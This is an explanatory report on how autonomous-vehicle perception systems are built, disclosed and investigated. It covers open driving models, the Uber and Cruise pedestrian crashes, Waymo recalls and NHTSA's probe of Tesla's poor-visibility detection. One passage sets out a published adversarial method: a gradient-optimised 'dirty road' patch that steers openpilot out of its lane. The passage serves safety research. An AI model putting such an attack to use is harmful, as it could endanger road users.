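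The carmaker XPeng relies mainly on cameras and has moved closer to Tesla's design. In November 2025 it presented a second-generation vision-language-action model that no longer turns the scene into words before choosing an action. Skipping this step saves time but leaves engineers no text to read. None of the three companies has published the weights or the detection errors of the networks in its cars.

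### Systems that anyone can download

NVIDIA's Alpamayo is the most advanced of the open driving models. NVIDIA has released its roughly 10 billion weights, code for running it, a simulator and about 1,700 hours of driving recordings, which are a small part of the training data. The model produces written reasons and a path from camera images without needing a list of bounding boxes, so researchers can't count the pedestrians it misses as they would for a detector. They have to infer from the path or the text whether it detected someone. NVIDIA presents the public version as a basis for research rather than a finished driving system.

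The commercial system NVIDIA is developing with Mercedes has more parts than the public weights. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe an evaluator that monitors the end-to-end model's confidence while the car drives and switches control to a classical driving program if confidence drops. This should help when the model is unsure, but not when it confidently mistakes a person for background. Tests on the public weights can't measure how well the switch works.

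Openpilot, by the American company comma.ai, provides driver assistance on public roads in several hundred ordinary car models. Owners install a small device with cameras facing the road and the driver. The code and trained weights are public, but comma.ai keeps most of its training data private. One network processes the road images and predicts a path, the lane lines and the cars ahead. Anyone can check in the code whether the lane lines on the screen affect the steering. In recent versions, the car follows the predicted path instead. It is not publicly known whether Tesla's occupancy output affects steering. A reader's comment on the Understanding AI article describes a separate safety processor in openpilot, called Panda, that checks commands before they reach the car. Its rules limit steering and acceleration, but they can't compensate for a failure to detect a pedestrian.

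Autoware is a self-driving system that began at a Japanese university. Its code and many of its trained networks are public. It has a classical modular design, and its lidar perception can use the heatmap detector CenterPoint, followed by a tracker. TIER IV, the company that leads much of the development, publishes accuracy scores for some of the detectors but keeps part of its training data private. Buses based on Autoware carry passengers on public roads in Japan, some of them at Level 4 on fixed routes.

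Baidu publicly released part of the code for Apollo, its self-driving system, in 2017. The code includes camera and lidar detectors, sensor fusion, tracking and planning, with trained weights for some of the networks. Developers have used it in test vehicles and small shuttles. It is not publicly known how much of this code Baidu's Apollo Go taxis still run, so a fault or a fix in the public version may not be present in the taxis.

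### Finding faults in open systems

The software-testing researchers Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun found a serious fault in Apollo's lidar perception in 2018. Apollo used a map to mark the area where obstacles mattered, mainly the road. Zhou and Sun reasoned that a few stray lidar points outside this area shouldn't make the software lose an object inside it. They took 1,000 recorded scans, added ten random points outside the area to each, and ran the perception software again. In 27 scans, the software no longer detected at least one obstacle on the road. When they added 1,000 points instead, this happened in 335 scans. A full scan has more than 100,000 points, so 1,000 points is less than 1 per cent of it.

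The method needs no labels, because the tester only compares two outputs of the same program, but the tester must feed altered sensor data into that program. Zhou and Sun reported the fault to Baidu, whose engineers confirmed that it could happen.

Access to the weights allows a more systematic search. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, published in 2021, Takami Sato and colleagues looked for a pattern on the road that would steer openpilot out of its lane. Training changes the weights to reduce an error. They kept the weights fixed and changed the pixels of a road patch instead:

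*x* ← *x* + *η* · ∂*J*/∂*x*

Here *x* is the brightness of a pixel in the patch and *J* measures how far the car departs from its lane. Without the weights, the researchers would have had to estimate the effect of each change by trial and error. They limited the patch to shades that looked like ordinary dirt. In tests on recorded drives, the attack succeeded in more than 97 per cent of cases. It took less than a second on average, which is faster than most drivers would react. The result shows that markings a driver would ignore can control the steering, although the attack applied to an old version of openpilot and accidental dirt is very unlikely to form such a pattern.

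Manalu and colleagues' study of written reasons also depended on open models, because outsiders can't edit the text inside a closed one.

In all three studies, researchers ran experiments instead of reading the weights. Zhou and Sun established that ten points made the system miss an obstacle, but they couldn't identify the weights responsible. A weight in an early layer affects the response to lorries, shadows and pedestrians, and its effect depends on thousands of other weights and on the image. With published weights, researchers can repeat experiments, calculate which pixels mattered in a given scene and disable parts of the network, but none of this gives them a general rule for when the network detects a pedestrian. A fault can therefore remain in a public network for years until someone happens to try an input that reveals it.

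### What each developer discloses

The table covers what the public can get, which may be less than regulators or carmakers receive.

| Developer | Architecture | Weights | Training data | Perception error rates | Safety case | Crash narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Main parts named | Secret | Kinds named, research sample public | None for its taxis | Method, not the full case | Public through NHTSA |
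| Tesla | Inputs, outputs and rough size | Secret | Sources named | None | None | Some redacted |
| Wayve | Broad outline | Secret | Sources and rough size | None | None in full | No regular release |
| Mobileye | Channels and checks named | Secret | Sources named | None | Argument for redundancy | Mostly through carmakers and operators |
| Zoox | Functions and separate checker named | Secret | Few details | None | Framework without results | Public through NHTSA |
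| Aurora | Main parts named | Secret | Few details | None | Structure, little evidence | Reports go to NHTSA |
| Baidu (taxis) | Broad outline | Secret | Few details | None | None in full | No regular release |
| Pony.ai | Broad outline | Secret | Few details | None | None in full | No regular release |
| XPeng | Broad outline | Secret | Rough size | None | None in full | No regular release |
| NVIDIA Alpamayo (public model) | Published | Public | Partly public | Path errors instead | None | Not a commercial fleet |
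| Openpilot | Public code | Public | Small part public | No full set | Safety rules, not a full case | No regular release |
| Autoware | Public code | Public for many networks | Partly public | Scores for some detectors | Up to each operator | Up to each operator |
| Apollo (open part) | Public code | Public for some networks | Samples public | No full set | Up to each operator | Up to each operator |

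Outsiders could measure many of the open systems' error rates by running the detectors on labelled recordings and counting missed objects by class and distance. Even a rough figure for a closed system would have to come from the company, a regulator or a crash investigation.

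## What have crash investigations and recalls revealed about perception failures?

Files from regulators and crash investigators describe what a particular car's software registered before the car did something dangerous, which company posts rarely do. The two fullest accounts are of an Uber test car's fatal crash in 2018 and a Cruise robotaxi's crash in 2023. Waymo's recall reports from 2025 and 2026 cover much newer software in much less detail. Regulators and investigators haven't published detection rates for the closed systems either.

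In a perception failure, the car's description of the road is wrong or incomplete, perhaps because a pedestrian is missing from it. In a decision failure, the description is good enough but the car acts badly on it. Engineers need to know which one occurred, because more training images won't help a car that recognised a hazard and drove on. Forecasts blur the line. If the software puts a pedestrian in the right place but expects her to stand still, the description is wrong even though no detector missed her. (NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's cars in poor visibility concerns another problem, whether a car notices that its cameras can't see.)

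### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Shortly before 10 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The car was traveling at 39 mph. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the probable cause was that the operator in the driver's seat was looking at her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The board also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture.

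The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs what the software did from data that Uber supplied and a playback of the sensor recordings. The system reported no sensor faults. Radar detected the woman when the car was about 110 metres away, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Sensor and label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar: vehicle | Not in the car's path |
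| 5.2 | Lidar: other | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Lidar: vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Lidar: vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar: switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Lidar: bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Lidar: bicycle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
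| 1.5 | Lidar: unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Lidar: bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to forecast its path. The first lidar detection also started without a history, although the radar had already estimated the object's speed. At a walking speed of 1.4 metres a second, the pedestrian would have moved 1.4 metres sideways between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact, which should have been enough to show that she was heading for the car's lane. But at 4.2 seconds the label changed from "other" to "vehicle", and the software treated her as a new, stationary object.

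Even when a label lasted long enough for the software to forecast the woman's path, the label was wrong. The software assigned goals by category and predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It therefore forecast that she would continue up the road beside the car, although she was walking across the road. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It gave pedestrians an explicit goal only near a crosswalk, so even the right label would not have given her the goal of crossing, though the software could have forecast her path from her movement if that label had stayed the same.

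At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second, during which the car travelled more than 18 metres. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

Uber also limited how hard the software could brake. The maximum deceleration, *a*, was 7 metres per second squared, and the maximum jerk, *j*, which is how fast the deceleration can build up, was 5 metres per second cubed. Full braking therefore took *t* = *a*/*j* = 1.4 seconds to build up, and the stopping distance from speed *v* was

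*d* = *vt* − *jt*³/6 + (*v* − *jt*²/2)² / (2*a*)

At 45 mph, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within its own limits, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds at that speed. It could have stopped in time if the software had forecast the collision at any point in the first three and a half seconds after the radar detected her.

If the car could not avoid a collision within those limits, the system was designed to sound an alarm and slow gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the impact speed. By a rough calculation, removing the one-second delay and braking immediately within the limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35. With the jerk limit of 20 that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have been about 23 mph. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, partly because the two sets of radars used the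 same frequencies. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and removed the delay. It then ran the recorded sensor data through a version from September 2018. Uber told the NTSB that this version correctly classified the woman from 88 metres away and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact.

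The claim is plausible, since the car needed only half that distance to stop. But the NTSB doesn't describe repeating the test, and developers who revise software after a crash know which scene it has to handle. The September version also contained other changes, so the replay can't show which change helped. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

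### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the taxi, which ran over her, stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

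Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out.

Until the Nissan hit the woman, detection worked well. The taxi's lidar first detected her 38 seconds before the taxi hit her, and the software correctly labelled and tracked her. With 4.8 seconds left, its forecasts for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the software only checked whether either would cross the taxi's path, not whether they would hit each other. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) also points out that the taxi sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian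 in a crosswalk.

The Nissan carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, and the taxi's labels and tracking became intermittent. The last correct label came 0.3 seconds before the taxi hit her. The taxi began to brake 0.05 seconds after that label because it had detected occupied space ahead, not because it had recognised a person. This supports the argument for occupancy detection as a backup, but the braking came too late to slow the taxi by more than half a mile an hour, and it hit her at 18.6 mph.

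Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. Yet Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This seems to conflict with its other figures. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, when the taxi was about 23 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 17.6 mph. At the average braking it achieved after the impact, the taxi would have stopped in about 7 metres. Exponent may have assumed a later or milder reaction, but it doesn't explain this in the published text.

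Exponent has better support for saying that a human driver would probably have hit her too, since people take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A computer can respond faster, and Koopman argues that the taxi braked slowly by that standard.

The taxi might have stayed where it first stopped if its software had registered a frontal impact, which would have triggered an emergency stop. The software used the latest tracked position of the object to work out where on the car a collision had occurred. The taxi's own body hid most of the woman from the lidar, leaving only a raised leg in view, and the track placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it. The software therefore registered a side impact, after which the rule was to pull over into the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but an error in its stored map made the software reject the spot,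 and the taxi moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping.

Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The taxi finally stopped because one of its rear wheels was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a loss of driving ability.

The missing label made no difference to what the Cruise taxi did after the impact, because its collision software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a person. In Tempe, by contrast, changing labels were a major part of the failure. Cruise's system misjudged the pedestrian's position by perhaps a metre or two, which was enough to trigger the wrong manoeuvre. An error of that size in a few frames might barely affect a detector's average precision.

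Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault, so the design was inadequate for the situation. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests a simple safeguard of waiting for a remote operator's confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already pulling over.

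Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change the collision software. According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, the company estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The range is wide because Cruise's cars had driven only a little over 5 million miles.

Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Staff didn't mention it in those meetings, intending to let a video show it, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Journalists saw a video that ended before the taxi hit the pedestrian. NHTSA received the full recording that day, but Cruise's written crash report left out the dragging.

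Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence so far didn't establish an intention to mislead. It had interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators, and Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors. The U.S. Attorney's Office later announced that Cruise had agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over its report to NHTSA (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

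Cruise also withheld much of the technical analysis as confidential. Two sections of about seven pages each are almost entirely blank, including their titles. Judging by their place in Exponent's report, they explain how the software interpreted the scene just before and after the taxi hit the woman (*inferred*), which is when its perception failed.

### Three Waymo recalls

Waymo issued three recalls between December 2025 and June 2026 over how its cars behaved near school buses, on flooded roads and in freeway construction zones. None of the three recall reports describes a collision.

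According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, cars stopped or slowed for school buses with flashing lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on while the signals were still active. Waymo had designed its system to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 software release changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions, and the system misclassified some cars as being in the way, then prioritized moving aside over staying put.

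The cars had evidently detected the buses, since they stopped or slowed for them. The forecast was wrong, and the ranking of priorities then led the cars to make an illegal manoeuvre. By Waymo's account, the failure was therefore mainly in decision-making. The remedy reversed the ranking, so that a car should stay put even if it seems to be in the way.

Waymo says its checking layer tests each path against traffic law. If the layer was already running in the recalled cars, it let through paths that broke school bus laws. It may have had no suitable rule, or it may have relied on the same wrong forecast. Waymo doesn't mention the layer in the recall report, so the reason is unknown.

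The flooded-road recall came after a single event. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and kept going. This looks like another decision failure, but the word "might" leaves room for doubt. Suppose the perception system gives a probability *p* that the water is too deep, and the planner stops the car if

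*p* · *C*(entering deep water) > *C*(stopping)

where *C* is the cost of each outcome. Stopping on a fast road has a cost too, because a car behind may not stop in time. If entering deep water is 20 times as bad as stopping, the car should stop whenever *p* is above 0.05. A perception system that gave *p* = 0.02 for deep water would have failed to recognise the danger. If it gave 0.3 and the car still drove on, the planner was at fault. Waymo hasn't published the probability or the threshold, or said whether its software works this way at all.

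Waymo kept its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This reduces the danger regardless of what went wrong, so it doesn't reveal the cause. In May 2026, Waymo was still developing a permanent fix for the 3,791 vehicles.

Waymo reported the construction-zone recall on June 12, 2026, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The July 2 version of Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that cars drove into closed freeway lanes because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. This wording allows for a decision failure, a perception failure or both.

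The report's list of events is more informative. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs that they did not recognise and into planned construction zones. That is a perception failure, although a correct map of the planned closures could have made up for it. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo uses "and/or" only for these seven. A car might drive between the cones because it missed the line of them, or because it recognised them but treated something in the open lanes as the greater danger.

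After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures. The Bay Area events came within a month of those restrictions. Seven cars making the same mistake in one day also suggests that the fault wasn't a rare chance error. Cars with the same software tend to respond to the same scene in the same way, whereas human drivers vary.

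The June software update improved recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Because Waymo corrected both possible causes at once, the results won't show which one was responsible, even if the update works.

### Did the school-bus remedy work?

Waymo finished installing the school-bus update on November 17, 2025. When NHTSA opened its recall query a year later, most of the incidents it had identified had happened after the update, according to Claims Journal. The Austin school district had recorded 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools another six. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA's public filing conceals the total number of incidents and that the query isn't a finding against Waymo.

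The incidents show that the update didn't end the behaviour, though it may have made it less frequent. The faulty release reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, two months before Waymo finished replacing it. If NHTSA counted incidents over a much longer period after the update, most of them could have come after it even if the rate had fallen. Comparing the rates would require the number of times the cars encountered a stopped school bus, which NHTSA requested in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

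Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the authorities act.

At least one later incident had a different cause, a remote assistant's mistake. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo that stopped for a school bus in Austin on January 12, 2026. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

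From outside, this looked like the behaviour in the recall, but the question suggests that the perception system was unsure about the signals (*inferred*), and a human error then sent the car on. An update that only changed the software's priorities couldn't have prevented that. If several later incidents were like this, Waymo would need to improve how its cars recognise bus signals, or what its remote assistants see and how they answer.

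### How much the documents disclose

Investigations and recalls can reveal rules that descriptions of a car's design leave out, because they start from something the car did wrong and work backwards. A diagram of an encoder, a decoder and a checking layer doesn't show that a car will move aside for a stopped school bus, and a list of cameras and lidars would not have shown that Uber's car waited a second before braking. Investigations and recalls can also correct a company's first account, as the Cruise investigations did.

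Recall reports give much less detail about perception failures than NTSB reports. The company writes its own recall reports, and Waymo's three are each four pages long. Waymo left the space for the cause of the defect blank in all three, although it explained the school-bus fault under another heading. None of the three shows how the car's labels, forecasts and speed changed over time. For the Tempe crash, the NTSB published enough of this data for anyone to calculate when the car could still have stopped. That calculation isn't possible for the flooded road because Waymo doesn't say how far away the car was when it detected the water.

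Recall reports can also leave out what an incident looked like to people in the street. In the school-bus report, Waymo stresses that there were no collisions and that the sensors could still detect people. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the Austin school district, which complained that a car drove on after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

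NHTSA can request far more than it publishes. In a letter sent a week before Waymo filed the school-bus recall, the agency requested video of each incident, with synchronised images of the car's planned path and its forecasts for other road users. If these didn't explain the car's behaviour, Waymo was to add views of what the perception system had registered. NHTSA also asked how the cars detect and classify stopped school buses. This material, none of which is in the recall report, would probably let an engineer separate a perception failure from a decision failure in most of the incidents.

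NTSB investigations are slower and cover fewer cases. The Tempe report took 20 months and concerned an experimental system that Uber had already changed. In March 2026, the NTSB said it was still investigating the Austin school-bus incidents. If its final report is as detailed as the Tempe report, it may show whether the car detected the extended stop arms before it sent the assistant a question about them.

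## Can a camera-only car tell when it cannot see?

The Waymo in Austin apparently had low confidence in its reading of the bus's signals, but a detector's confidence doesn't always drop when its images are bad. Low sun or thick fog can hide a car ahead while the detector still reports with high confidence that the road is empty. A car that relies on cameras therefore needs a separate estimate of how clear their view is. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether Tesla's system for estimating this works.

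### Why a white image can pass for an empty road

Fog scatters light on its way to the camera, so distant objects fade into the background. Their contrast *C* falls with distance *d* as

*C* = *C*₀ e^(−*βd*)

where *C*₀ is the contrast close up and *β* measures the thickness of the fog. If *β* is 0.02 per metre, a dark car keeps 37 per cent of its contrast at 50 metres, 14 per cent at 100 and 5 per cent at 150. Glare does its damage inside the camera. Stray light brightens part of the image, and pixels that face the sun may reach their maximum value, after which they hold no information about what is in front of them.

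Many detectors compute the probability of a pedestrian in each cell of the feature map as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), with *z* = *b* + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *f*ᵢ

where the *f*ᵢ are the image features, the *w*ᵢ are weights and *b* is a constant. Fog weakens the edges that produce strong features. If every feature fell to zero, *z* would equal *b* whatever was on the road. Engineers often start training with *b* at about −4.6, because nearly all cells contain only background, and that gives *p* = 0.01. If *b* stayed there, a blank image would produce a 99 per cent probability of "no pedestrian" in every cell, much like a clear image of an empty street. Real features don't all vanish, and a washed-out image can also produce objects that aren't there. But nothing in the formula moves *p* towards 0.5 when the evidence disappears.

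### How software can estimate visibility

The most direct method is an image-quality classifier, a network trained on pictures that people have labelled clear, foggy, dirty or obscured by glare. It outputs a probability that the view is degraded, and the car warns the driver when that probability passes a threshold.

Setting the threshold is hard because bad visibility is rare. Suppose it occurs in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and the classifier catches 95 per cent of the bad minutes but also raises an alarm in 1 per cent of the good ones. In 100,000 minutes, it would correctly flag 95 bad minutes and wrongly flag 999 good ones, so about nine in ten alarms would be false. Drivers learn to ignore a warning that is usually false, and if the car also brakes at each alarm, the false ones are dangerous. A higher threshold removes many false alarms, but it also delays or prevents real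 warnings.

Labelling the pictures is also difficult. A hazy picture may still show everything that matters, while a fairly clean one may have too little contrast to reveal a grey lorry 120 metres ahead. A useful label would give the distance at which the detector would still find a hazard, but nobody can judge that by glancing at a picture.

Another approach is to estimate the detector's own uncertainty. Engineers can train several detectors separately, run them on the same image and measure how far their answers spread:

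*u* = (1/*M*) Σₘ (*p*ₘ − *p̄*)²

Here *M* is the number of detectors, *p*ₘ the answer of detector *m* and *p̄* the average. Five detectors might give a half-hidden pedestrian probabilities from 0.2 to 0.9, which is a good reason to slow down. On a white image all five might give 0.01, so *u* would be close to zero. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Yaniv Ovadia, Emily Fertig and colleagues damaged test images by increasing amounts and found that uncertainty estimates generally got worse as accuracy fell, although those from groups of networks held up best. Tesla's two chips can't provide this comparison if, as Tesla says, they run copies of the same networks.

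A car with several kinds of sensor can also check whether they disagree. If radar keeps detecting a vehicle 90 metres ahead and the cameras don't, then either the radar echo is false or the cameras can't see that far. Repeated mismatches, unlike a single one, are good evidence that the cameras can't see far enough. This method only works when there is an object to detect, so it gives no warning on an empty foggy road, and a pedestrian may reflect too little radar to trigger it. A camera-only car can compare what it detects with a stored map, for example by checking whether an expected traffic light has come into view. Tesla's ordinary navigation maps are too imprecise for this to work well.

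Whatever the method, the warning has to come early. At 65 mph a car covers 29 metres a second. If the driver takes 2.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs

29 × 2.5 + 29² / (2 × 7) ≈ 133 metres

to stop. In the fog described above, a stationary car 133 metres away has 7 per cent of its contrast left. A warning one second before impact comes 29 metres away, before most drivers would have touched the brake.

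### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened its investigation on October 17, 2024, after four crashes in which a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD) had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

NHTSA first investigated how well FSD handles poor visibility. Its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defined the alleged defect as a failure to detect such conditions fully or respond to them appropriately. The definition excluded conditions that a car can overcome itself, using wipers in ordinary rain or headlights in the dark. By 2026 NHTSA had narrowed the question to Tesla's "degradation detection system", the software that should detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn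 the driver. The narrower question suits driver assistance, which doesn't have to handle thick fog as long as it hands control to the driver in time.

NHTSA closed the first stage on March 18, 2026 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026) and opened an engineering analysis the same day, in a second document with the same title. It must complete this analysis before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, 2026). The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with one death and one reported injury.

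In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and NHTSA found that in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The detector and the software meant to catch its failures had therefore failed together, which is the main weakness of having both rely on the same images.

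Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla's own analysis concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which implies that Tesla expected no effect on the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency was concerned about the updated system as well as the original, and it planned to examine six more recent incidents.

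Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is not enough information to work out how often FSD crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA believes Tesla may have under-reported crashes for part of the period, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented it from identifying them consistently. Calculating a rate would also require the miles that FSD drove in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA has since asked for monthly mileage with FSD on, though not for a breakdown by visibility.

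### What NHTSA disclosed by asking

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. The public *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) mentions several things that Tesla has barely explained publicly, if at all.

| Term | What NHTSA discloses | What it asked Tesla for | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Radar Saves Us" | Tesla submitted a document with this title earlier in the investigation | Related messages, tests and reports, and any connection with design changes | September 23 |
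| "Regressions" | Tesla often uses the word as a metric in internal documents | The definition, and whether it has changed | September 23 |
| Direct photon count | Tesla referred to this capability on an earnings call in 2025 | How it works, which cars have it, and whether it would have helped in the crashes | September 23 |
| Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker | Both are updates with training data and trigger thresholds to account for | Size of the training data, thresholds, and counts of correct and false detections | August 12 |
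| "FSD Degraded" alert | In 2024 Tesla changed it from red to yellow and removed the chime | The reasons, and any tests of the effect on safety | August 12 |

NHTSA writes that "Radar Saves Us" appears particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public, and its title isn't evidence of them. "Regression" ordinarily means that something works worse after a software change than it did before, but Tesla may define it differently.

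The two failsafes are probably image classifiers (*inferred*), since NHTSA asked for their thresholds and the number of training examples with fog, glare and dust. How they work together and how many bad scenes they miss are *unknown*. NHTSA also asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more missed detections. If Tesla raised a threshold to reduce false alarms, its answer should show the effect on missed detections.

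Tesla has said that direct photon counting eliminates degradation from glare. The name suggests that the network receives the camera sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed image (*inferred*). Processing can discard detail in very bright and very dark areas, so using raw readings could help considerably. It couldn't recover detail from a pixel already at its maximum, and it would help less in fog, which removes contrast before the light reaches the camera. NHTSA asked for test results and for any differences between hardware versions.

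NHTSA also asked for figures that would allow the stopping calculation above to be done with real numbers. These are the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and the time it takes to recognise a hazard to visibility, alert the driver and switch off after the hazard comes into view. The agency also listed 15 public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk, including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and asked whether each is accurate. A driver who believes the whiteout claim has less reason to watch the road closely in those conditions.

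Tesla's answers were due on August 12. A week before, the company asked for six more weeks on eight of the 24 requests, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those to September 23. The eight include the requests about "Radar Saves Us", regressions, photon counting and the individual crashes. No answer from Tesla to the July letter appears to be public, so it is unknown whether the company met either deadline. Tesla had an earlier response in the case withheld in full as confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). By early December 2026, there was no public sign that NHTSA had closed the investigation or obtained a recall.

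A separate NHTSA inquiry, PE25012, concerns situations that FSD should handle in clear weather. It covers cars that ran red lights, entered opposing lanes, went straight from turn-only lanes or broke the rules at railway crossings. Electrek (2026) reports that the agency opened the inquiry in October 2025 for about 2.88 million vehicles. By December, the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports that might be relevant, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

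For each crash in that inquiry, NHTSA asked how FSD had classified the signals and signs, whether that classification was correct, and what manoeuvre FSD planned. With those answers, an engineer could tell whether the network missed a red light or detected it but did not respond to it. Tesla's answers were due in January 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records that the agency was still granting extra time for some of them on March 20.

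### The dispute over radar

Tesla started building cars without forward radar in May 2021. Its main argument for the change was that radar and camera data often conflicted. NHTSA dates the first version of the degradation detection software to the same change.

In principle, an extra measurement should help even if it is poor. If a camera estimates the speed of the car ahead as *v*₁ with a typical error *σ*₁, and radar estimates it as *v*₂ with error *σ*₂, the best combination is

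*v* = (*v*₁/*σ*₁² + *v*₂/*σ*₂²) / (1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²)

With errors of 2 metres a second for the camera and 0.5 for radar, the combined error is 0.49, slightly better than radar alone. But the formula only works if both sensors measured the same object. Suppose the camera measures the car ahead at 30 metres a second, but the radar echo comes from a stationary bridge. Radar gets sixteen times the camera's weight, so the combined estimate is 1.8 metres a second, and the software brakes as if the car were almost stationary.

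In a 2021 conference talk, Andrej Karpathy showed that Tesla's old radar measured height poorly and couldn't tell a bridge from a stopped vehicle. In another recording, radar lost and regained a hard-braking car six times in quick succession, while the camera-only estimate stayed smooth. These are real faults, but Tesla chose the examples, and they don't show how the two sensors compare in fog or glare. Karpathy added in a later interview that every extra sensor has to be bought, calibrated and supported with its own software, which takes engineers' attention away from the cameras. Even a cheap part is a large expense across millions of cars.

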